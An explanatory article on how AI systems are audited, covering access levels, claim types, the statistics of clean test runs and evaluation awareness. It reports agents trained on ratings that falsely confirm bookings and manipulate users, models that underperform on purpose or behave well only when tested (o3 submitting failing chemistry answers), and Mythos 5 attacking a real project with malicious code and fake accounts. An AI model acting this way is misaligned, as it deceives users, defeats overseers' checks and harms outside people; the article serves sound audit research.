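# Auditing AI systems by design review, adversarial audit and behavioural testing

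## What auditors examine and what access they need

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, and often of the organisation that built it, to establish whether the system meets a standard or whether its developer's statements about it are true. Companies audit their own systems, outside firms do it under contract, and journalists and researchers examine products that they can access only as ordinary users. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. To check compliance, auditors mostly verify compliance claims, which are statements that a system obeys a rule. What an auditor needs in order to check a claim depends on which part of the system the claim is about.

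### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Suppose an airline runs one for customer service. It chats with customers, changes bookings and pays refunds. Customers rate each chat afterwards, and the airline uses the ratings to train the agent further.

The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and scaffold together. But it matters to an auditor which of the two enforces a rule. If the airline caps refunds at $100, the cap may be a check in the scaffold's code, which customers can't get past whatever they say, or a sentence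 in the instructions, which the model usually follows. The two look the same to customers until someone finds wording that gets the model to exceed the cap.

The reward function is used in training, and customers never interact with it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, the reward function scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The result is a policy, the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The airline's reward function could be a single line of code that returns the star rating. Real ones usually combine several signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's final behaviour. Even small changes to the reward function can have measurable effects. In experiments on a customer-support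 agent, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that a bonus term set at 0.2 cut the rate of made-up content in the agent's text answers from 32.5% to 26.7%, but the agent also answered fewer requests in text. Someone at the company has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) concludes that banks should give a reward function the same review, approval and version control as a written risk policy.

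The evaluation function, or grader, decides whether the system passed a task or test. People easily confuse it with the reward function, and sometimes the same code serves as both. Anthropic's guide outlines graders for a refund task much like the airline's. One checks the database for a processed refund. Another checks for the required tool calls, including an identity check and a payment of no more than $100. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy. The guide also separates the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A grader that reads only the agent's closing message will pass a booking agent that says the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

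The airline's customers are graders of this kind. They see the chat and not the database, so they rate a false confirmation as highly as a true one, at least until they discover the error at the airport. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built nearly this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to mark the model down when it admitted the error. Over training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

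The last two categories are training data and logs. Training data are the texts, example conversations and ratings from which the model learned. Logs from use record conversations and tool calls. Training logs record scores and settings, and usually accompany checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points during training. Agents also have parts that fit less neatly into these categories. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists planning components, long-term memory, tool selectors and guardrails among the parts a reviewer should examine.

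### Three methods

In a behavioural test, the auditor gives the system inputs and judges only its outputs and actions. For the airline's agent, an auditor might script a thousand conversations in which the booking tool fails and count how often the agent admits it. This provides the most direct evidence of behaviour, but only in situations the tester thinks to try. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and toxic language on their manipulative models, the scores often looked no worse than before training, because those tests did not measure manipulation.

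OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's behavioural tests generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new version, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The released model was markedly sycophantic, validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

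OpenAI's staff knew what was in the reward function and had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but they still missed the problem. The design could have given them a reason to write the missing test.

An architectural review examines how a system is built and trained: its components, permissions, reward function, evaluation function and training records. Lu and colleagues set out a procedure for reviewing the agent's structure. The reviewer establishes what the agent is for, collects the laws and policies that apply to it, turns these into requirements for quality and guardrails, and then checks whether the architecture can meet them in concrete scenarios. The procedure's intended users include outside experts auditing for regulatory compliance. Lu and colleagues warn that project documents are often incomplete, so the reviewer has to get much of the information by talking to the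 team. An agent also decides many of its own steps while it runs, so a reviewer cannot predict everything it will do from a diagram. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the guardrails as the main point of control.

In an adversarial audit, the auditor assumes that the system or its operator may be hiding a fault and actively searches for it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes one version, "alignment auditing", as a structured search for hidden objectives. Auditors search the training data for suspicious material, try to draw the objective out through conversation, and look for traces of it in the model's internal activity. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this kind of search, which is meant to find unexpected failures, with ordinary audits, which test for failures that somebody anticipated.

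The term "adversarial audit" has a second use. The Spanish auditing organisation Eticas, in its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), uses it for an audit that outsiders conduct without the developer's cooperation, for instance by scraping a platform or setting up fake user accounts. AlgorithmWatch uses "adversarial" for its own independent audits of platforms, and AI Forensics' *Looking behind the code* applies it to methods of collecting data that platforms do not supply. Here the word describes the relationship between auditor and company, and the fault may not be hidden. Eticas acknowledges that such an audit can begin only after deployment, when effects are visible, and does not aim to assess the whole system conclusively. Some writers would not call it an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access for the audits it proposes.

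"Adversarial audit" can mean a search for hidden faults or an audit without the operator's cooperation, and an audit can be one without being the other. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may work in the developer's office with the developer's full help, and a journalist with fifty fake accounts may be measuring something the company would readily admit. It is clearer to use the term only for the search for hidden faults.

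### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between kinds of access, and much later work on AI audits builds on this distinction. The paper takes the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about a system rather than access to the system itself.

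Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. With it, the airline's auditor can run test conversations, write manipulative prompts by hand, search for such prompts automatically, or try attacks developed on a different, open model. The auditor cannot examine components separately. If the agent declines to reveal another passenger's details, the auditor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters if the airline later replaces the filter, because the model may not refuse on its own.

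White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. They can also retrain the model. With gradients, auditors can search much more efficiently for inputs that break the system. Retraining on a few examples can bring out an ability that the developer's safety training had suppressed but not removed.

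Access to activations allows a different kind of argument, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with political sycophancy, where a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare answers to conservative and liberal users and report finding no difference so far, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model has no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to. If it succeeds, that shows little, since a model may represent a fact without acting on it. The airline has a version of this problem. In a therapy-style setting, Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of users rewarded harmful responses, the model learned to identify those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An auditor who samples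 conversations at random could easily miss that.

Grey-box access covers many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Casper and colleagues also propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. They offer this in response to the companies' main objection, that deep access risks leaks.

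Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, approval emails, records of computing use and staff interviews to the list of things an auditor might ask for. This material lets an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it and focus tests where problems are likely. White-box access does not show an auditor everything, although its name suggests that it does. The weights do not contain the reward function in any readable form, so an auditor could have all the weights of the airline's model and still not know that it learned from star ratings. The training code would show this immediately, even to someone without access to the model.

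Authors also define these categories differently. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, but the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access by the logs, instructions and tool-call records of a deployed system. By that definition, an airline that rents its model from a developer has only grey-box access to its own agent. An audit report that states only "white-box access" therefore gives readers little information. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose both their access and their methods.

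Casper and colleagues quote Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, as saying that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) test a related question, how much seeing inside the model helps an auditor, and find that the answer varies a lot with the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they got and how much of the target model they could see.

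One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs. The lobbyists' preference for input-output testing is therefore fairly well supported for claims about outputs.

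Seeing only a model's predictions works badly when the developer cheats. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect these swaps. Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the model's internals raised the average to roughly 0.7.

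Detecting lies by large language models fell in between. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer. Access to more layers barely raised the average. The best-equipped detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but dropped to 0.67 on other kinds. The fairness and manipulation results come from toy classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures should not be applied to products, though the pattern still seems believable.

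Tlaie and Farrell (2025) observe in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators mostly get black-box access. A few developers now host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company. Developers also have an incomplete view of their systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appears in a developer's controlled tests. Some proposals bundle model access and information into fixed packages. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, ties three such levels to the EU's code of practice.

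### Five types of compliance claim

Several existing schemes sort audits by what they examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants regulators to have access to evidence on a company's policies, its processes and their outcomes. Urman et al. (2024) cite an older division between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which examine its outputs. A finer division is useful for systems that learn from a reward.

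| Type of claim | Example for the airline's agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: what the system does | It confirms a non-existent booking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 chats | Behavioural tests; chat logs compared with the booking database |
| Capability: what it is able to do | It cannot pay a refund above $100 without a person's approval | Permissions in the scaffold; determined attempts to break the limit |
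| Reward: what its training rewards | A false confirmation never scores higher than an honest report of an error | Reward code; scores in the training logs |
| Process: what the developer did | Two reviewers approved every change to the reward function before training began | Approval records; staff interviews |
| Version: whether the audited system is the deployed one | The agent that the auditor tested in March is the agent that customers used in April | Release records; checks on the live system |

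Behaviour and capability claims are easy to confuse because both concern a system's outputs. If an audit reports that the agent has never paid an excessive refund, it is describing the agent's past behaviour. The claim that the agent cannot pay one is about capability and is much stronger, but the auditor may be able to settle it by checking the scaffold's permissions, without any test conversations. For a capability of the model itself, such as writing a convincing phishing email, there are no permissions to check, so the auditor has to try hard to elicit it, by retraining the model if possible.

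A claim about reward concerns which behaviour gets rewarded, whether or not the code mentions that behaviour. The airline's reward code returns the customer's rating, and the customer cannot tell a false confirmation from a true one. The claim in the table is therefore false, even though no line of the code mentions false confirmations. To see that, a reviewer needs to know what the customer can see when giving the rating, which is not in the code.

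A developer's claim that it followed a process can be true even if the resulting product is bad. OpenAI ran its usual tests, expert checks and user trial before releasing the sycophantic update, so an auditor who asked only whether these steps had taken place would have concluded that they had.

Version claims can lapse quickly, as the same episode shows. Within about five days from 24 April 2025, ChatGPT's users went from one version of GPT-4o to the update, then to the update with altered instructions, then back to the earlier version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A platform can also deceive an auditor by answering the auditor's queries differently from its regular traffic, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists among the known ways to game an audit. A separate problem is evaluation awareness,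 a model's ability to pick up signs that it is being tested, which can change behaviour even when the version stays the same.

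## What passing a behavioural test can show

Suppose the airline's auditor runs 3,000 test conversations, and the agent never confirms a booking that does not exist. The auditor can use this result to set an upper limit on how often the agent makes this error, but not to conclude that it never does. More tests without an error would lower the limit. Whether the limit also holds for real customers depends on how closely the tests resemble real conversations and whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

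### How many clean tests a claim needs

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one task. Its probability of passing one test is 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, its probability of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have just a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

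Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests find no invented bookings, the 95% upper bound on the rate of invented bookings is 1 in 1,000. This is just enough to support the airline's claim that its agent invents a booking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 chats. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such audits would find no invented bookings. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

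Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how many tasks the system handles. If a large developer's agent handles 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 10,000 failures a day, and 3,000 clean tests cannot rule that out. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, or three days of traffic. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the fault, strictly speaking, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

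Tests of language models are also often not independent. An auditor may write a few dozen scenarios and run each many times, or have another model paraphrase them. If the 3,000 conversations come from 100 scripts, each run 30 times, the auditor learns a lot about those 100 situations. But as a sample of the situations customers get into, the conversations may be worth little more than 100 independent tests, for which the bound is 3%.

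### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, an auditor would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. A common alternative was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the versions would rarely all fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that showing the versions failed independently would take an equally infeasible amount of testing.

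Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, a flat prior) and then sees t hours without a failure should give a probability of t/(t + s) to another s hours without one. When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system with a clean record has an even chance of getting through the same amount of work again. If a system handles 10 million tasks a day, 3,000 tests without a failure give it an even chance of getting through the next 26 seconds of use without one.

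A booking agent doesn't need to be as reliable as flight software, but a rule such as "the model never helps anyone make a nerve agent" requires reliability nearer that level. An auditor cannot confirm that a model follows such a rule by counting the tests it passes.

All of these calculations assume that the tests contain the same mix of chats as real use. Suppose the airline's agent gives a false confirmation in 5% of the chats in which the booking system times out halfway through a payment. If only 1 test in 1,000 includes such a timeout, the expected number of failures in 3,000 tests is 0.15, and the agent has an 86% chance of showing no failures. If a storm then grounds flights and so many passengers try to rebook at once that one chat in ten times out this way, the failure rate rises to 5 in 1,000. That is five times the bound the auditor reported, because the bound applies only to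 the mix of chats that was tested.

One reply is that an auditor can often predict rare failures. A model has some probability of giving a bad answer to each query, and an auditor can measure that probability even when the sampled answers are all fine. The auditor can either compute how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful output or run the same query many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises. By extending the trend, they forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

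This forecast improves on the 3/n rule, but the test queries must still come from the same distribution as the real ones, so the storm would make this forecast unreliable too. The trend must also continue beyond the data. It would not if a fault appeared only in response to a secret phrase, because ordinary queries would not reveal it. Researchers sometimes plant such faults in models. Extrapolating from 3,000 queries to 1,000 times as many covers 3 million, which is less than a third of one day's traffic at 10 million tasks a day.

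### When the system can recognise the test

More tests, or better chosen ones, can reduce all the errors described so far. They may not help if the system behaves differently because it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software recognised an emissions test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows what an auditor can still infer in this case.

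The argument starts from an evaluation regime, E, a test protocol that allows only a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and actions. For the airline's auditor, these are all the conversations that the scripts could produce. An alignment hypothesis, θ, describes how the agent would behave in every possible history, whether or not a test covers it. It could be a goal, a set of preferences or a list of rules, and the proof works for any of them.

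Each hypothesis has a policy, π(a | h, z), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h when it also has information z. An agent is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal, Z(E), that gives even weak evidence of whether the test regime is in force. The agent does not need any concept of a test. For the airline's agent, the signal could be passengers with no booking history or unusually tidy spelling. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes strategic dependence, where the agent pursues different objectives in different settings, from fragility, where it has merely learned habits that work on test-like inputs, but the auditor can't tell them apart within the test.

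Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results the same probability. The hypotheses equivalent to the true one form its indistinguishability set. Theorem 1 then has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some whose policies can depend on the signal.
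3. At least two different hypotheses have policies that coincide on all the tested histories and diverge elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that no behavioural test using regime E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof begins with the probability of any test history. For each value of the signal, this is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the agent's actions. The overall probability is the average of these products over the values that the signal takes during tests. The evaluator's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses and, by the third assumption, so are the agent's. Every history, and so every set of results, therefore has the same probability under both, and no way of scoring the results can distinguish the hypotheses better than chance.

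The proof is short because it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Any finite test leaves some behaviour unobserved, but evaluation awareness makes that behaviour much harder to reach. An auditor who has missed an ordinary fault will probably find it by running more ordinary tests. If the fault disappears whenever the input looks like a test, a million more recognisable tests will all miss it, and the 3/n bound will keep falling while the failure rate in real use stays the same.

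Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, and let I be the information that the signal gives about the setting. Then V ≤ √(2I), so with no information there can be no difference. But even a weak signal can allow a model to behave differently in real use. Suppose 10% of real tasks contain some detail that no test contains. In an even mixture of tests and real tasks, a model that used this detail would classify 55% correctly, barely better than guessing. It could still pass every test and fail on 10% of real tasks. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 real tasks by limiting how well the model can distinguish the settings, an auditor would have to know that even the best guess is right no more than 50.05% of the time.

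A toy simulation shows how an unsafe agent can pass a behavioural test. The agent crosses a grid with lethal lava tiles, and in all the test layouts the safe bridge has visible guardrails. One version of the agent always avoids lava, while another takes a shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Across 100,000 test episodes each, the failure rate was 0.009% for the first version and 0.008% for the second. In the simulated deployment, where only half of the layouts had guardrails, the rates were 0.024% for the first and 48.4% for the second.

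Santos-Grueiro then trained a real language model to behave this way. About 1,500 examples were enough to teach Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output a label for "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and a label for "comply" when they announced deployment. On new user prompts, it output the correct label 100% of the time in both cases. An auditor who tested it only with the evaluation announcement would see only refusals.

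The model no longer behaved as trained when the announcements were reworded. It gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases with paraphrased announcements (15.9%). Two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and the valid ones were nearly all refusals, 458 when the wording meant evaluation and 501 when it meant deployment. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that a test result may not hold under slightly different conditions. That reading is fair, but the result also means that the model had learned particular phrases rather than the idea of being tested, and an auditor who reworded the announcement would have noticed the problem immediately. The experiment shows that such a policy can exist in a language model and that training one deliberately takes few resources.

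Santos-Grueiro's paper gives much less reason to think that ordinary training produces a policy of behaving well only when tested. A common objection to the theorem is that training favours simple solutions, and that "behave well" is simpler than "behave well when tested". Santos-Grueiro replies that standard training easily produced the conditional policy. But the training data explicitly specified that policy, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

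Behavioural tests remain useful despite the theorem. Santos-Grueiro calls them indispensable for measuring capabilities, and a failed test refutes a claim that the system never fails. A clean result is not evidence of deception, since an honest system would produce it too. The theorem rules out identifying a single hypothesis about everything the agent would do, but compliance auditors rarely need that. They need to know how often the agent breaks a particular rule. Hypotheses that the tests cannot distinguish are a problem for them only if some of those hypotheses predict that the agent will break the rule in real use and are plausible enough to worry about.

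### Evaluation awareness in current models

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It has assessed models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before release, and its *A Science of Scheming* summarises the results. In September 2025 Apollo found evidence that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed on tests and was strongly evaluation-aware. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

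In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had seen so much evaluation awareness in early versions that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. This is the only refusal among the 16 assessments Apollo lists for August 2024 to July 2026.

Many of the other assessments end in a comparison. Apollo, for example, found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used as baselines. A comparison is easier to defend than an absolute claim, but a new model that recognises tests more often than the old ones did may only appear to be better. Other assessments are based on capability, such as the finding that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. A low score counts as a pass in these assessments,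 so a model can pass by doing badly on purpose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing set.

Most evidence of evaluation awareness comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A model may write there that a task looks like a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so researchers have to change the reasoning to find out whether it affects behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

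o3 meets the definition of an evaluation-aware agent, but the theorem concerns systems whose behaviour in tests is identical to that of a well-behaved system. o3 still took covert actions in 13.2% of cases when its suspicions of being tested were left in place. The tests revealed the fault but understated its size by a little under half. An auditor could accept that error if it were stable, but there is no reason to expect tests of the next model to understate the fault by the same factor.

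A model can also be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, in which researchers looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity. They found unmentioned awareness in 6.5% of cases and mentioned awareness in 0.8%. A different method, which translates internal activity into text, found unmentioned awareness in 16% of cases. Neither estimate of unmentioned awareness is exact, because such methods can pick up information that has no effect on behaviour and the translating model can produce false text. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common, which is better evidence that the awareness affects behaviour.

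O'Brien reports a similar gap from tests of Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who relied on the disclosures would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. The 80% figure cannot be used directly in Santos-Grueiro's bound because it does not include how often the model mistook real use for a test.

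Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need more than black-box access, including the power to edit a model's reasoning and suppress its awareness of being tested. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from such access, but the o3 result supports its conclusion, since nobody could have obtained that result by prompting alone.

### A replay in which the target was real

One incident suggests that a model's beliefs about its surroundings sometimes matter less than the preceding discussion implies. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on hacking tasks when the model left the exercise and tried to attack a real open-source software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the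 model treated the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the events to test whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

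After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Kumari reports that in a separate replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

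People usually excuse bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model knew nothing was at stake. Mythos 5 often wrote that nothing was at stake, but its reasons were poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Contrary information changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the belief looks more like a justification for the attack than its cause.

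For this model and this behaviour, a test was a good guide to real use, as the original incident had already confirmed. A weakness of the replay is that the model may have suspected it was simulated, which is why the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of trying, they read its chain of thought to see why.

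| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
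| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect score, but it would be unwise to rely on either. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, so it might well attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test. Even if a model did not suspect a test, the number of scenarios would limit what a perfect score shows, because a model that fails in about 3% of scenarios could still pass 100 in a row.

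A model may behave better than usual if it thinks it is in an alignment test, but it may also behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% may overestimate what it would do on the real internet. AISI still advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. That advice is hard to dispute after July, because a model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one.

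### Better behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that evaluators of AI agents focus too much on whether the agent succeeded and too little on how. The two perfect scores in the table illustrate this argument. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the airline's, two customer-service agents both get a "satisfied" rating within five minutes. One asks questions and solves the problem, while the other immediately gives a full refund, which will teach customers to complain.

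Cherep and colleagues state this formally. Let M be the score and φ the property the evaluator cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If two policies have the same M but different φ, then M does not identify φ. A good behavioural test adds a measurement B, taken from the agent's sequence of actions, that must differ whenever φ does. For the refund agent, B could be the number of turns in the conversation as complaints get harder. An agent that takes two turns for both a misspelled name and a lost suitcase is probably following a script.

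This is the same kind of reasoning about identification as Santos-Grueiro's, but the result is more hopeful because many differences between systems show up in their actions if somebody looks. It fails when φ concerns the agent's behaviour outside tests and the agent can tell whether it is being tested. In that case, no B that uses only tests the agent can recognise will separate the two policies.

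An auditor can still test for that dependence by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same. Cherep and colleagues recommend such controlled interventions, and describe a system that intercepts real web pages and alters details such as prices and ratings before a shopping agent sees them. The agents were far more sensitive to these details than human shoppers were. AISI's replay used the same method, varying whether the target was real. The auditor does not need to know what the model believes, but must guess which cues might matter, and the test will miss any cue that nobody thinks to vary.

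The other approach is to remove the cues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test software whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from records of real deployment. That was in April, and by October AISI was setting aside some of its GPT-6 Astra results because the model so often suspected a simulation. A realistic test may therefore be useful only briefly, and an auditor who reports a clean result should also report how well the model being audited, rather than an earlier one, could tell the test from real work.

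Cherep and colleagues describe research on models' internal mechanisms as complementary to behavioural tests, and they warn that failing to detect an ability does not show that it is absent. But they argue that nobody can fully predict from an agent's design what it will do, because it chooses its own sequence of actions in surroundings that keep changing.

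## What can be inferred from an agent's design

A reviewer can often work out from an agent's design what behaviour will be rewarded, even if nobody can predict everything the agent will do. The airline's agent learns from customers' star ratings, so any behaviour that raises ratings is rewarded, including behaviour the airline never thought of. This is easy to see with one agent and one reward, but in a system with dozens of interacting parts, reviewers need a method for finding what the design gives an agent an incentive to influence.

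### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Arrows never form a loop. A decision node is something the agent chooses, and a utility node is something its training maximises. Every other node is a chance node (a "structure node" in the paper), whose value depends on randomness and on the nodes with arrows into it. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can see that variable when it chooses.

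The airline's agent needs only four nodes. "Message" here stands for everything the agent does in a chat, including its tool calls.

| Node | Type | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | Decision | Problem solved; customer's mood |
| Problem solved | Chance | Customer's mood; rating |
| Customer's mood | Chance | Rating |
| Rating | Utility | None |

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can gain utility by influencing X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path, a route that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to the utility. The airline had this path in mind:

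message → problem solved → rating

It also built this one:

message → customer's mood → rating

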